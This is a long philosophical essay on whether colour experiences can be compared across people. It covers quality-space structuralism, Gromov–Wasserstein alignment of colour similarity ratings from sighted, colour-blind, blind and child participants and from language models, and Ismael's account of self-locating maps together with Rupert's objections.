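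A structuralist can reply that a colour also has relations outside its plane, but these help only if they distinguish the two planes. Suppose that every hue is 10 units from every mood and that colour and mood have no other relations outside their planes. We could then swap all the hues with all the moods without changing any distance. The structuralist needs some further asymmetry, such as that colours seem to cover surfaces while pleasure usually doesn't.

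Paßler and Doerig look for the asymmetry in how the brain uses each plane. Signals from the eyes drive one plane, which the brain uses to sort and compare objects. The other responds to events that matter to the person and affects what the person approaches or avoids. They suggest that two groups of neurons with the same structure could exchange functions if someone connected each to the other's inputs and outputs. We therefore can't tell from the geometry of the activity alone whether a dimension stands for red and green or for displeasure and pleasure.

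They derive this conclusion from a more general requirement that a neural structure must shape behaviour as well as resemble the structure of experience.

1. Neural structures match the structure of experience.
2. Under normal conditions, people's similarity ratings follow the structure of their experience.
3. The neural match can explain why the ratings do so only if the neural structures influence behaviour in a way that preserves their structure.
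4. So structuralists who want to test their view must look for neural structures that have this influence.

A neuron's location doesn't meet the requirement, because if a surgeon moved the neuron but kept all its connections and signals the same, the person would behave the same way. A structure must also affect behaviour in an orderly way, so that small changes in the structure make small differences to behaviour. And the brain must use the relations between its states, not just the states one at a time. Honeybees, for example, fly the distance another bee's dance indicates, but they don't compare dances to work out how far apart two patches of flowers are.

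The brain could contain the right structure without using it. Suppose three groups of neurons respond most strongly to red, orange and blue respectively, but the next stage of processing receives a signal only from the most active group.

| Colour shown | Activity of the three groups | Signal to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 9, 6, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Orange | 6, 9, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Blue | 1, 1, 9 | 0, 0, 1 |

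In the original activity, red is about 4.2 units from orange and 12.4 from blue, but in the signal to the next stage, every pair is about 1.4 units apart. An experimenter who scanned the three groups would find that red resembles orange, but nothing later in this pathway could use the resemblance. Paßler and Doerig note that some researchers have proposed a "winner-takes-all" process like this for colour. V4's ring of colours is therefore not enough to show that V4 is the basis of colour experience.

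Kob thinks that a neural structure can matter even if no later process reads all of it. Similar patterns of activity usually involve many of the same neurons, so they tend to have similar effects. He also cites evidence that differences between people's neural structures correlate with differences in their judgements. This is some evidence that the brain uses the structures, though the two sets of differences could have a common cause. The winner-takes-all example shows that similar patterns can have different effects, so researchers need to check each case.

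Paßler and Doerig also apply their requirement to integrated information theory. Disabling a silent neuron changes a brain's cause–effect structure but not its current activity, so they conclude that similarity ratings can't measure such structures. This inference is too quick, because a quality space draws on judgements about many colours, and a neuron that is silent for red may fire for blue. Disabling it could therefore change the space as a whole, even if it doesn't change what the person says about a tomato now.

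The main argument shows only that if a neural structure had no orderly effect on people's ratings, the ratings would not be evidence of it. It doesn't follow that the structure's effects help to make the experience what it is. For that conclusion, Paßler and Doerig rely on two further claims: that what a brain state represents depends on how the brain uses it, and that this content settles what the experience is like. Someone who thinks that character could differ while content stayed the same will reject the second claim.

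If we do accept it, structuralism becomes a form of functionalism. An experience's place in a quality space depends on what causes its neural state, how that state affects comparisons with other states, and what the person does as a result, all of which are parts of its functional role. The structuralist then faces the usual doubts about functionalism, since machine B could have the same space as A, and the nation of China could have the same space as a person.

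Defining experiences by their position in a space of similarities gives functionalists an answer to the problem of grain, because differences between two brains matter to whether their experiences are alike only if they change the distances between experiences. On this view, experiences can also match by degree, so a tomato looks nearly the same to two people whose colour spaces differ slightly.

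### Combining comparison with integrated information

Hendren and colleagues, who include Giulio Tononi, want to combine similarity judgements with integrated information theory. The theory's supporters work out the internal structure of an experience partly by introspection. They can describe, for example, how the parts of visual space overlap and include one another. But nobody can find parts in redness by introspection, so colour needs another approach.

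They propose to begin with comparisons, in roughly these steps:

1. Use people's similarity ratings to construct a space of colours.
2. Identify the groups of neurons that support colour experience.
3. Calculate the cause–effect structure of each group, or of a simplified model of it.
4. Look for a feature of these structures that makes the structure for red more like the one for orange than the one for blue, and so on for all the measured similarities.
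5. Treat that feature as a guide to the hidden structure of colour experience.

Researchers don't yet know which neurons to use, and the calculations would be very demanding. The authors call their idea of a structure for each colour a placeholder.

They say that ratings can show how colours relate for one person, and whether someone else's colours relate in the same way. Ratings can also answer questions that introspection leaves open, such as whether most people find a dry red wine more like a sweet red or a dry white. But a match in these relations is only a necessary condition for two experiences to be the same. Some of Ann's and Ben's experiences must differ if their colours relate differently, but even if the relations match, their experiences may still differ in internal structure.

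On this account, sameness of experience consists in sameness of internal structure, and position in a quality space is evidence of it. Hendren and colleagues think this also answers Newman's objection, because the measured relations would follow from the structure of each experience rather than from how an observer chose to pair things up.

However, the search for the right feature could bring back Newman's objection. Cause–effect structures are very complex, and the authors acknowledge that two of them may line up in more than one way, such as by brightness instead of hue. With so many features to choose from, researchers could probably find one that reproduces a ring of colours whether or not it has anything to do with experience. A fairer test would be to choose the feature using some of the colours, then predict the ratings for the rest, or the ratings given by people with red-green colour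 blindness. Success would show that the feature tracks how colours compare, but not that it is what red looks like, since a theory that identified red with a functional role could make the same predictions.

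## Comparing colour experience without assuming that the words match

Ann and Ben can each rate how different pairs of colours look, and a computer can turn each set of ratings into a quality space. To compare the two spaces, we have to decide which of Ben's colour experiences corresponds to which of Ann's. Researchers usually pair them by stimulus, matching Ann's experience of a red card with Ben's experience of the same card. But if we want to find out whether the card looks the same to both of them, we can't begin by assuming that these two experiences correspond.

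### Pairing colours by what causes them

The usual method is representational similarity analysis. The researcher makes a table of each person's ratings, lines up the tables so that corresponding entries concern the same two stimuli, and calculates the correlation between them. A correlation of 1 means that the entries rise and fall together perfectly. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the method assumes a fixed matching between the items in the two systems.

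Suppose Ann rates how different three coloured cards look to her. She rates red and orange 1 apart, orange and blue 3, and red and blue 4. Ben has the same three colour experiences, but different cards cause them. The red card looks to him the way the orange card looks to Ann, the orange card looks the way the blue one looks to her, and the blue card looks the way the red one looks to her. He therefore rates red and orange 3 apart, orange and blue 4, and red and blue 1. The correlation between the two sets of ratings is −0.5, which does not reveal that Ann and Ben have the same three experiences.

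A high correlation can mislead too, because it would be 1 if Ben's colours were exchanged in a way that preserved every distance.

### Letting the distances choose the pairing

We can avoid the assumption by hiding which card caused which of Ben's experiences, which we label a, b and c. We know only that he rates a and c as 1 apart, a and b as 3 apart, and b and c as 4 apart. We then look for the pairing with Ann's colours that best preserves the distances.

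Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport does this for any number of items. The name comes from the problem of moving piles of sand from one set of places to another as cheaply as possible. Here each of Ann's n colours starts with 1/n of the sand, each of Ben's must end up with 1/n, and the computer chooses where the sand goes so as to minimise

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ,

where the sum runs over every choice of i, j, k and l, and

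- Dᵢⱼ is the difference between Ann's colours i and j;
- D′ₖₗ is the difference between Ben's colours k and l;
- Tᵢₖ is the amount of sand that goes from Ann's colour i to Ben's colour k, and Tⱼₗ is the amount that goes from j to l.

A term adds to the cost when the plan matches i with k and j with l, but the distance between i and j for Ann differs from the distance between k and l for Ben. With three colours and no splitting of piles, each matched pair has T = 1/3. Each distance enters the sum twice, once in each direction, so the cost is 2/9 of the sum of the squared mismatches. The table gives all six pairings.

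| Ann's red | Ann's orange | Ann's blue | Squared mismatches (red–orange, orange–blue, red–blue) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | a | b | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| a | c | b | 0, 1, 1 | 0.44 |
| b | a | c | 4, 4, 0 | 1.78 |
| a | b | c | 4, 1, 9 | 3.11 |
| b | c | a | 9, 4, 1 | 3.11 |
| c | b | a | 9, 0, 9 | 4.00 |

Only one pairing makes all the distances match. Splitting a pile between two of Ben's colours always produces a mismatch, because Ann's colour is at distance 0 from itself, while Ben's two colours are some distance apart. When we turn over the cards, c is the blue one. The distances therefore show that the blue card has the same place in Ben's colour space as the red card has in Ann's.

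If all three distances were equal for both people, all six pairings would match the distances exactly, and the method would provide no basis for choosing one. Palmer's isomorphism constraint therefore applies to this method too.

Real ratings also differ because people use scales differently. If Ben gave every pair of colours twice Ann's number, no pairing of his colours with hers would make their ratings match exactly. To correct for this, *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which applies the method to emotions, gives both sets of ratings the same overall distribution before aligning them.

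With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one pairings, far too many to check. The computer starts from a random plan and improves it in small steps until no small change helps. Since it may stop at a poor plan, researchers repeat this hundreds of times and keep the plan that best matches the two sets of similarity relations. They use the colour labels only after that, to see how often the plan has paired a colour with itself.

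### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, used this method on ratings from 426 people with normal colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. The colour-blind participants had reported being colour-blind and had also taken an online test with numbers hidden among coloured dots. Most probably had some form of red-green deficiency. In each trial, a participant saw two coloured circles for a quarter of a second and rated how different they looked on an eight-point scale.

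The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled ratings in groups of 128 people. They drew two non-overlapping groups at random, estimated a colour space for each and aligned the two spaces, repeating this 20 times for each kind of comparison. The table shows how often a colour's best match in the other group was the same colour, and how often the same colour was among the best three or five matches.

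| Groups compared | Best match | Best three | Best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with normal colour vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Both colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One of each | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Expected by chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Groups aligned well with others that had the same kind of vision, but hardly aligned with those that had a different kind. A correlation would have made groups with different kinds of vision look much more alike. In one comparison between a normal and a colour-blind group, the ratings correlated at 0.66, but the best match was correct for only 1.1 per cent of the colours. Kawakita and colleagues think the alignment probably failed because reds and greens lie close together in the colour-blind space, even though the two spaces have a similar overall shape.

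The good alignment between groups with normal colour vision supports Hardin's claim that human colour experience is irregular. If the average colour space had an exact symmetry, a pairing that swapped colours would have fitted no worse than the correct one, and the computer should often have found it instead.

Two large random groups from one population have nearly the same average, however much their members differ, so a match between groups doesn't show that the tomato has the same place in Ann's colour space as in Ben's. If half of all people rated red and orange 1 apart and the other half rated them 5 apart, every large random group would average about 3. Kawakita and colleagues accept that they have not compared individuals, which they estimate would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. They plan to collect these ratings.

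They also treat matching structures as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences, and suggest that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. But an alignment can fail for other reasons. Groups of fewer than 128 people didn't align reliably even when everyone had normal colour vision, because there were too few ratings. A shortage of ratings can't explain why normal and colour-blind groups failed to align, since groups of the same size aligned when they had the same type of colour vision. But that failure doesn't show that every colour looks different to the two groups, since some colours, such as blue and yellow, might look the same to both.

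### Children and adults

Adults have spent years hearing that orange is a warm colour and that it lies between red and yellow. Their ratings might reflect what they have heard as well as how the colours look. Young children have heard less, so a match between their ratings and adults' would be better evidence about experience.

Moriguchi, Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing color qualia structures through a similarity task in young children*, asked children and adults to rate the similarity of pairs of colours on a four-level scale. Participants did not have to describe the colours in words. The researchers concluded that the two groups' colour experiences have similar structures. They also reported small changes with age in colour categories and in the distinction between warm and cool colours.

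Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, argue that the reported effects of age could come entirely from careless answers. They added noise to the adults' ratings, including a share of random answers that fell from 20 per cent for simulated three-year-olds to 5 per cent for simulated twelve-year-olds. This reproduced the reported effects.

Random answers can shift an average rating because the scale has ends. Suppose every child would rate a pair 1 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random answers average 2.5, so a group that answers at random a fifth of the time averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1.3. A group that does so a twentieth of the time averages about 1.08. The children would seem to change their minds about the colours as they grew up, when they had only become more attentive. The simulation removes the evidence that something changes with age, though it doesn't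 prove that nothing does. The broad similarity between children and adults remains.

Bosten and Franklin also doubt that such ratings reveal anything specific to experience. Models of basic colour signals in the visual system predict the ratings well, so a difference between two people's ratings could arise anywhere from the eye to the cortex. This is a fair reason not to attribute the difference to some special stage where experience occurs. But a change in the eye can change how things look. If a child's cones made red and orange harder to tell apart, the two colours might well look more alike to the child, and the ratings would then accurately reflect the experience.

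### Predicting a colour from other people's brains

*Large-Scale Color Biases in the Retinotopic Functional Architecture Are Region Specific* (Bannert and Bartels, 2025) compares brain activity instead of ratings. Fifteen people lay in a scanner and watched a black-and-white chequered pattern move across their field of view, according to *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing* (Dolan, 2025). A computer used these scans to match patterns of activity in one brain to those in another. The participants then saw expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. A program trained on the other participants' brain responses to the rings could identify the colour a new person was seeing more often than chance.

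The researchers aligned the brains without using any colours, so they had not assumed that red produces the same activity in everyone. They found that it does to some extent, partly because brain areas that map the visual field respond more strongly to some colours in some parts of it. For example, certain areas responded more to yellow near the centre of gaze and more to red or green further out. These preferences differed between brain areas but were consistent across people.

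The method might detect someone whose cone pigments were swapped. If a red card produced the cortical activity in this person that a green card produces in everyone else, the program should classify the card as green while the person called it red. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if colour preferences in the cortex depended on the cone signals in the right way.

Bannert told Dolan that people's colour experiences could still differ drastically, because the relation between brain activity and experience might vary between people. Someone who holds that the same laws of nature connect every brain with its experiences will reject this, since on that view exactly the same brain activity always comes with the same experience. But the experiment found only partial similarity in brain activity. Technology Networks' *Do we all see red the same way* points out that the scanner averages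 activity over millimetres of tissue, so it may miss fine details of how neurons code colour. The experiment also didn't include blue, and all the participants had normal colour vision.

The result also doesn't directly support structuralism. The program used where the brain responded to each colour. It could have worked even if the response to red were not more like the response to yellow than like the response to green, which is the kind of relation structuralists care about.

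### A colour circle without colour vision

People who have never seen a colour can also say which colours are alike. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*, tested 16 students who had been totally blind since early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at an average age of about 15, and 16 who could see. Each student received 36 cards, in print or braille, one for each pair of nine colour names. The students ranked the pairs by similarity, counting two colours as similar if they blend into each other.

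The rankings of all three groups produced a circle that ran from red through orange, yellow, green and blue to violet. The circle of those who had always been blind differed only in that gold and yellow had swapped places, as had purple and violet. Ten of these students said they had not thought of a rainbow or colour wheel. They had learned about colours mostly from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on what to wear.

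People again differed in ways the average does not show. The circle accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 per cent for those blind from infancy, and just 8 per cent for one of them. Shepard and Cooper (1992), in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted*, found that the rankings of totally blind people all fell outside the range for people with normal colour vision. But in *How the Blind "See" Colour* (Saysani, 2017), people blind from birth again produced something close to the usual circle. They had also learned what people associate with each colour.

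Other research has found the same mixture of likeness and difference. In *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, a report on work by Judy Kim and her colleagues, Barratt (2021) writes that blind people develop a rich understanding of colour through language alone. In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults judged how natural it sounds to call one object redder than another. Both groups found this most natural for two red objects, less so for a red and a purple one, and least for a red and a blue one. The similarity of the colours affected the sighted group's judgements more.

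Colour-blind people provide a more direct test, because the same person can judge both the colours and their names. When Shepard and Cooper gave them only the names, their rankings produced the normal circle. When they judged the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They knew that red and green are very different colours, but the red and green samples looked alike to them.

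Saysani then showed colour-blind people cards with the colour names printed on them, and the collapsed circle opened out. The printed word "green" may have changed how the card looked to them, but a simpler explanation is that they used what they knew about green. If so, even ratings of colours that people are looking at can mix knowledge with experience.

Kawakita and colleagues' participants saw no colour names, and the colour-blind groups' ratings didn't match those of people with normal colour vision. This doesn't establish that the ratings came from experience rather than knowledge of colour words, because someone who can't tell a red circle from a green one doesn't know which word to apply and so can't use that knowledge. People with normal colour vision could have recognised each colour and then relied partly on what they knew about it. The large number of colours makes this less likely,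 since people don't learn from everyday language how one slightly dull blue-green compares with another.

### Language models' ratings

Language models can produce the same kind of ratings. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) asked two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate every pair of the 93 colours. The models received each colour as a code for how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. For comparison, they also calculated the distances between colours in two standard colour systems. RGB uses the amounts of light directly, and LAB adjusts them so that distances approximate how different the colours look to people.

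| Compared with people with normal colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB correlated more strongly with human ratings than GPT-3.5 did, but aligned with them less well. GPT-4's success therefore can't come just from converting the colour codes into distances in one of these colour spaces.

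GPT-4's ratings were compared with the average ratings of all 426 people, while the two human groups compared with each other had only 128 members each, so their averages were noisier. GPT-4's higher figure (91.4 per cent, against 51 per cent for the two groups) therefore doesn't mean that it matches people better than they match one another.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old models, and later researchers have asked where colour structure occurs inside language models. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared the models' internal states with LAB. The match was strongest in the early and middle layers and declined towards the output, where a model chooses its next word. Descriptions that contained a basic colour term such as "red" produced a closer match. Since LAB aligned poorly with human ratings, these results do not establish that the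 models' colour structure matches human colour experience.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (Wickramanayaka and Oizumi, 2026) compares sixteen image-processing networks with human similarity judgements, using both correlation and Gromov–Wasserstein alignment. CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, matched the human judgements most closely.

Blind people's rankings support the conclusion that, for nine colour names, language contains enough information to reconstruct human colour space. The evidence from GPT-4 is less clear, because its developers may have trained it on images as well as text. A version of GPT-4 given patches of colour also aligned well with people, though slightly less well than the version given the colour codes.

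### Whether these matches refute structuralism

A critic of structuralism might use the blind students' colour circle as follows:

1. If relations of similarity fix how colours look, then anyone whose colours have the same relations as a sighted person's has the same colour experiences.
2. The judgements of people blind from birth put the colours in nearly the same relations.
3. People blind from birth don't have those colour experiences.
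4. So relations of similarity don't fix how colours look.

Even if the match had been exact, the argument would fail, because its first step is about relations among experiences and its second is about what people judge. Someone deaf from birth can learn which musical keys are closely related without having any experiences of keys. Marmor's blind students knew in the same way how colours compare for people who see them. A counterexample to structuralism would need two people whose colour experiences stand in the same relations but differ in character.

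Blind people's judgements are more of a problem for some methods of finding colour experience in the brain. Paßler and Doerig required that the right neural structure systematically influence similarity judgements. A blind student's brain presumably contains something that represents orange as closer to red than to blue and guides the student's ranking of the cards. If any structure with this influence counted as colour experience, the blind student would have colour experience.

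A structuralist could ask us to compare more relations. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, for example, argues that we should compare whole structures of experience before concluding that two people's are equivalent. But people can learn many of these relations through language too. Saysani's blind participants knew the usual associations of colours as well as their order.

A better answer is that the structure must belong to perception. Light has to cause the states, and the subject has to use them to tell coloured things apart. The blind students' knowledge doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the states of a model that only reads about colours. A model that compares patches of colour might meet it, so a structuralist who doubts that the model sees anything needs a separate account of which states are conscious. Rosenthal's view leaves room for one because he separates a state's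 quality from whether the state is conscious. Kawakita and colleagues also decline to infer from the alignment that language models are conscious or have experiences like ours.

On this view, structuralism can still be true, but similarity ratings are weaker evidence. A match between two sets of ratings supports a match in experience only to the extent that other explanations are less likely. Shared knowledge explains a match well when people rate colour names, but less well when young children rate colours they can see or when adults rate shades that everyday words don't distinguish.

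The relations might still allow someone to work out which colour is which. Marmor thought that a person blind from birth who suddenly gained normal sight could not point to the things that colour names apply to. But suppose that she knew how all 93 colours compare, and that human colour space is as irregular as the alignments suggest. She could compare 93 unlabelled cards by eye and find the only pairing of cards with names that fitted what she knew, which would identify red by its relations alone, as the computer did.

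A critic will say that she had known red's relations for years but learned how red looks only when she saw the card, so its look must be something more than those relations. A full structuralist can answer that knowing how experiences are related is different from having experiences related in that way, and that she gained the experiences only when she began to see.

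## The role of contents in a self-locating model

The woman who gained her sight had known for years how all the colours compare. She was rather like someone who has an accurate map of a city but doesn't know which street she is on. The philosopher Jenann Ismael uses a similar comparison to explain why complete scientific knowledge can seem to leave experience out. The comparison also suggests judging whether two experiences are alike by the role each plays in the model a subject uses to locate itself in the world.

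### What makes a mark the dot

Wall maps often have a red dot labelled "you are here". In *Abusing One's Position*, Price (2012) recalls a couple in an American airport who were trying to find themselves on such a map. The man pointed to the dot in the key beside the map and concluded that they were "right off the map". The dot in the key had the right colour and label, but it didn't mark anyone's position.

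A dot on a wall map marks a place partly because the dot is at that place. In a map that travels with its user, something else must make one mark the dot. In *The Situated Self* (2007), Ismael treats the mind as containing such a map, and describes putting a red dot on it as "a quite complicated statement about how it figures functionally in determining my movements". Robert Rupert quotes this passage in a review of the same title (Rupert, 2007) and illustrates it with someone who wants to leave a room.

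Suppose someone's inner map puts the door at (5, 8), where the first number counts steps east and the second counts steps north. The map also has a mark H at (5, 2) and a mark K at (9, 8). If wanting to leave makes her walk six steps north, H is the "you are here" dot. If it makes her walk four steps west, K is the dot. The shape and colour of the marks don't affect which one is the dot.

Simpler creatures may manage without a dot to mark their position on a map. Price describes Ismael's use of an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which the people of Z-land discuss the weather without mentioning a place, because they always mean the weather where they are. They need a map, and a way to mark their position on it, only if they start to travel or meet people from elsewhere. Ismael agrees in *Responses to Symposiasts* (2011) that an agent can act without representing itself in the first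 person. A frog can catch the fly in front of it without a map showing them both.

### Two navigators with different inks

Under the proposed criterion, two experiences are alike if their contents play the same part in the model each subject uses to locate itself in its world and act. This is a special case of functional role, because it considers only the links that help a subject keep track of where it is and what to do.

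The criterion deals well with point of view. Dora stands at (5, 2) facing north, with a tomato at (5, 3). Emil is in another town, at (40, 11), facing south towards a different tomato at (40, 10). Both have a tomato one step ahead, so both place their tomato in the same position relative to the dot. Fay stands at (6, 3), also facing north, and sees Dora's tomato one step to her left. Dora and Fay see the same object, but Dora's experience is more like Emil's. A criterion based only on which object each person saw would wrongly count Dora's experience as more like Fay's.

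The criterion's implications for colour are less clear. Suppose Dora and Emil now walk through the same valley with maps in different inks.

| Feature | Dora's ink | Emil's ink |
|---|---|---|
| Lake | Blue | Red |
| Forest | Green | Blue |
| Road | Red | Green |

Dora and Emil are both thirsty, and on both maps the lake is two squares north of the dot. Dora walks towards the patch that is blue on her map and Emil towards the one that is red on his, and they reach the lake together. If they exchanged maps but kept their own keys, Dora would follow the blue ink into the forest. An ink's role depends on how the map's user responds to it, and blue plays the same role for Dora as red does for Emil.

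The example is neutral on whether the character of an experience corresponds to the work an ink does or to the ink itself. If it corresponds to the work, Dora's and Emil's experiences of the lake are alike. If it corresponds to the ink, their experiences differ and the criterion misses the difference.

Dora's map also differs from a mind in having a viewer. She looks at the map with her eyes, but nobody sits inside her head looking at an inner map. *Précis of The Situated Self* (Ismael, 2011) rejects the idea of an inner user and treats the agent as the physical embodiment of its self-model. An "ink" in the mind would have to be a feature of the states that guide movement, not a colour that someone inside sees.

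### "Here" and the corner table

Ismael's 1999 article, *Science and the Phenomenal*, supports neither reading directly. Ismael imagines herself at the corner table of a café, at the point marked (c, b) on her map. Being here and being at (c, b) are the same property. She proposes that, similarly, being in pain and having certain nerve fibres fire are the same property, and she leaves the physiological details to science.

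People resist the second identification because they can be wrong about their nerves but not about being in pain, and someone in pain can sensibly ask whether those nerves are firing. Ismael points out that the same is true of "here". She can misread her coordinates, but she can't be wrong that she is here, in the sense that she can always point to the spot. Nobody concludes from this that "here" is a private place separate from the one her coordinates give.

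Ismael applies this to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision in a black-and-white room and then sees a tomato. On Ismael's account, Mary's theory was already complete, but she still learns how it connects with her own experience, as a lost traveller with a perfect map learns where they are on it.

Ismael compares nerve firings that nobody feels to places that nobody occupies, but this comparison works less well for zombies. An empty table differs physically from an occupied one because nobody is sitting at it, whereas a zombie's world has the same bodies in the same places as ours. Ismael allows that the relation between a person and their conscious states may appear on the physical map without being recognisable as that relation. If it does, a physical duplicate would stand in the same relation to its own states and so would not be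 a zombie.

### Inversion as a gap in knowledge

Ismael's account of inverted colours builds on an example from *Doublemindedness* (Ismael, 2006), in which a filing cabinet holds a file on each thing in a room, including the cabinet itself. The file on the cabinet can't contain a copy of all the cabinet's contents, so it contains only a note reading "see cabinet". Every other file then both represents something in the room and serves as a sample of itself.

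Two cabinets might hold the same information on different paper in different ink. An entry about its own ink would read "this is blue" in one and "this is black" in the other. Similarly, people can use their own experiences as samples, in thoughts such as "this is what seeing red is like".

People are less able than the cabinets to describe their samples, because public words pick out experiences only by their links to public things. According to Ismael, saying that an event is "like this" therefore makes no sense without adding for whom. Two people looking at the same tomato can't share one experience of it to use as a common sample.

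*The Situated Self* concludes that inverted colours remain possible, but attributes this possibility to a limit on what people can know and tell one another rather than to a non-physical ingredient in the world. It holds that comparisons of experience between people are unavoidably relational.

Comparing two people's experiences is like explaining left and right by radio to someone on a distant planet with whom you share no visible objects. You can explain that left is the opposite of right, but not easily which side is which. You could describe the 1957 experiment in which Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues showed that a form of radioactive decay is not mirror-symmetrical. This irregularity in nature would help you identify left and right, just as the irregularities of colour space helped in matching 93 colours. If the two of you met, you could hold up your hands and compare them, but two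 people cannot compare their experiences in this way.

This makes it doubtful that the gap is only one of knowledge, since a gap in knowledge requires a fact that someone fails to know. If Dora's quality is a physical property of her brain, that fact might be whether Emil's brain has the property too. A scientist could check this, just as anyone could open both cabinets and compare the ink. But Rupert reports that Ismael doesn't want Dora's concept of her own experience to apply to the same physical property in someone else's brain. In a note to the *Précis*, Ismael describes particular qualities as things that people can't compare across minds. If the comparison is meaningless, Dora and Emil are not ignorant of anything, and Ismael's position is close to the Frege-Schlick view. If it is meaningful, she still needs to say what would make it true that their experiences match.

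James Dow's 2008 review, reprinted in *Two Reviews of "The Situated Self" by J. T. Ismael* (2010), draws on Ismael's chapter on inverted colours to attribute to her a "subject dualism", on which phenomenal properties belong to subjects outside space and time. Dow quotes a passage from the book that does describe such a view. But in the *Précis* Ismael says her view is compatible with there being only one basic kind of thing, and this is better evidence of her considered position.

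Another difficulty is deciding which properties of a state count as samples. A file has a colour, a weight and a smell, and a brain state has a temperature and a location as well as a pattern of activity. Most of these properties make no difference to how anything looks. Closer To Truth's *Ismael's Reflexive Representation and Situated Self* mentions the worry that nobody can pick out the relevant ones without circularity. Defining them as the properties the subject is conscious of would assume what the account was supposed to explain.

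### Self-representation without experience

Ismael denies that a self-locating model is enough for experience. In *Doublemindedness* she says that attempts to define consciousness as self-representation are as misguided as dualism. In the *Précis* she says that many systems have a self-model that guides their behaviour but are not conscious.

She thinks self-models explain something else: why people's knowledge of their own experience is so unlike their knowledge of the brain. Full knowledge in one medium doesn't always help with another. Even if you know every sound in a recording of the *Moonlight Sonata*, you can't tell which blot on the printed score stands for the first note unless you know how the two media correspond. People similarly represent their own states in two ways, by having them and by describing them, and even a complete description doesn't supply the link between the two.

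The criterion under discussion uses Ismael's model but isn't hers. In her cabinet analogy, the quality of an experience corresponds to the paper and ink, and two cabinets can function in the same way with different inks.

### Rupert's objections

Rupert's objections are about how an inner map comes to represent anything. They matter here because the criterion compares experiences by their contents, so it needs an account of what those contents are. He mostly sets aside the chapter on inverted colours, which he found less problematic than the rest of the book.

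He points out that the dot has its role only if the subject already has definite desires. The woman who walked four steps west might have K as her dot and want to leave by the door, or have H as her dot and want to reach a window at (1, 2). Her movement fits both possibilities, so we need to know what she wants to tell which mark is the dot. But the map was meant to help explain the contents of her desires.

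A single walk fits many combinations of dot and desire, but far fewer would fit everything the subject would do when thirsty, tired or late, from every starting point. We could use Lewis's method for defining several mental states together to define the dot and the desires by this whole pattern of behaviour. But this would make the criterion less specific, because the part a content plays would depend on most of the subject's mind.

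Rupert also doubts that the dot does much to connect a map with the world. Ismael compares the dot to the temperature at which the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales agree, −40. If you know only that the scales agree there, you can't convert 20 °C to Fahrenheit. You also need to know that one Celsius degree is as large as 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees. 20 °C is 60 Celsius degrees above the shared point, so it is 108 Fahrenheit degrees above it, or 68 °F.

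Ismael acknowledges that one point is not enough, but says that a few well-placed points can fix the rest of a space, provided it has no unbroken symmetries. This condition caused trouble for quality spaces. If two of Dora's experiences could swap places without changing the overall arrangement, a few fixed points might still leave open which was which.

Food tastes different after you brush your teeth, so Ismael suggests that a mature concept of saltiness has roughly the form "what causes this taste in such-and-such conditions". Rupert also objects to this suggestion, because a subject would then need concepts of the conditions, and those concepts may need further conditions to fix their own content. He isn't certain that this leads to an endless regress, but he sees no evidence that children learn this way. A child who calls a white wall green under green light seems to have made a mistake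 about green, not to have used a concept of green-in-ordinary-light at the wrong time.

Rupert prefers the simpler theory that a mental state represents whatever it has the right causal or informational link to. A representation of oneself can also get its content this way, through its link to the person. If he is right, the dot is one more piece of content and has no special role in determining what the other pieces represent. People would still use it to find their way, but the content of an experience of red would come from its link to red things. Dora's and Emil's colour experiences would then have the same content if tomatoes and other red things had the right link to both, but we could still doubt whether red looks the same to them.

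### Other theories of a self in the model

Several other philosophers and scientists give a model of the self, or of the subject's perspective, an important role in their accounts of experience. They disagree about whether this model determines what an experience is like.

In "Appearance Properties?" (2006), Andy Egan responds to the problem that inverted colours raise for representationalists, which *Inversion against intentionalism* sets out with two perceivers, Invert and Nonvert, who look at a violet. Egan suggests that experiences represent features that things have only relative to a perceiver at a time. Being nearby is such a feature, because a lake can be near Dora and far from Emil, and both can be right about it. The violet could likewise have one appearance relative to Invert and another relative to Nonvert.

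On this account, self-locating content determines phenomenal character, and perceivers with inverted colour experiences differ in that content. But we still need to know which feature each of them represents. If it is a tendency to cause a certain kind of experience in the perceiver, we have to identify that kind of experience first. The kind of experience would then explain how the perceivers differ, while self-location would explain only how both can be right.

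Perspective raises a similar question about shape. A tilted coin looks different from one that faces you, although you see both as round. According to Mendelovici, the philosopher William Lycan first accounted for perspectival experiences by giving them layers of content, and later by saying that they represent relational properties. Being tilted away from here might be such a property. The relational account works quite well for shape, because we can describe the relation between the coin and the viewer geometrically, without mentioning experience. It is hard to find such a relation for red.

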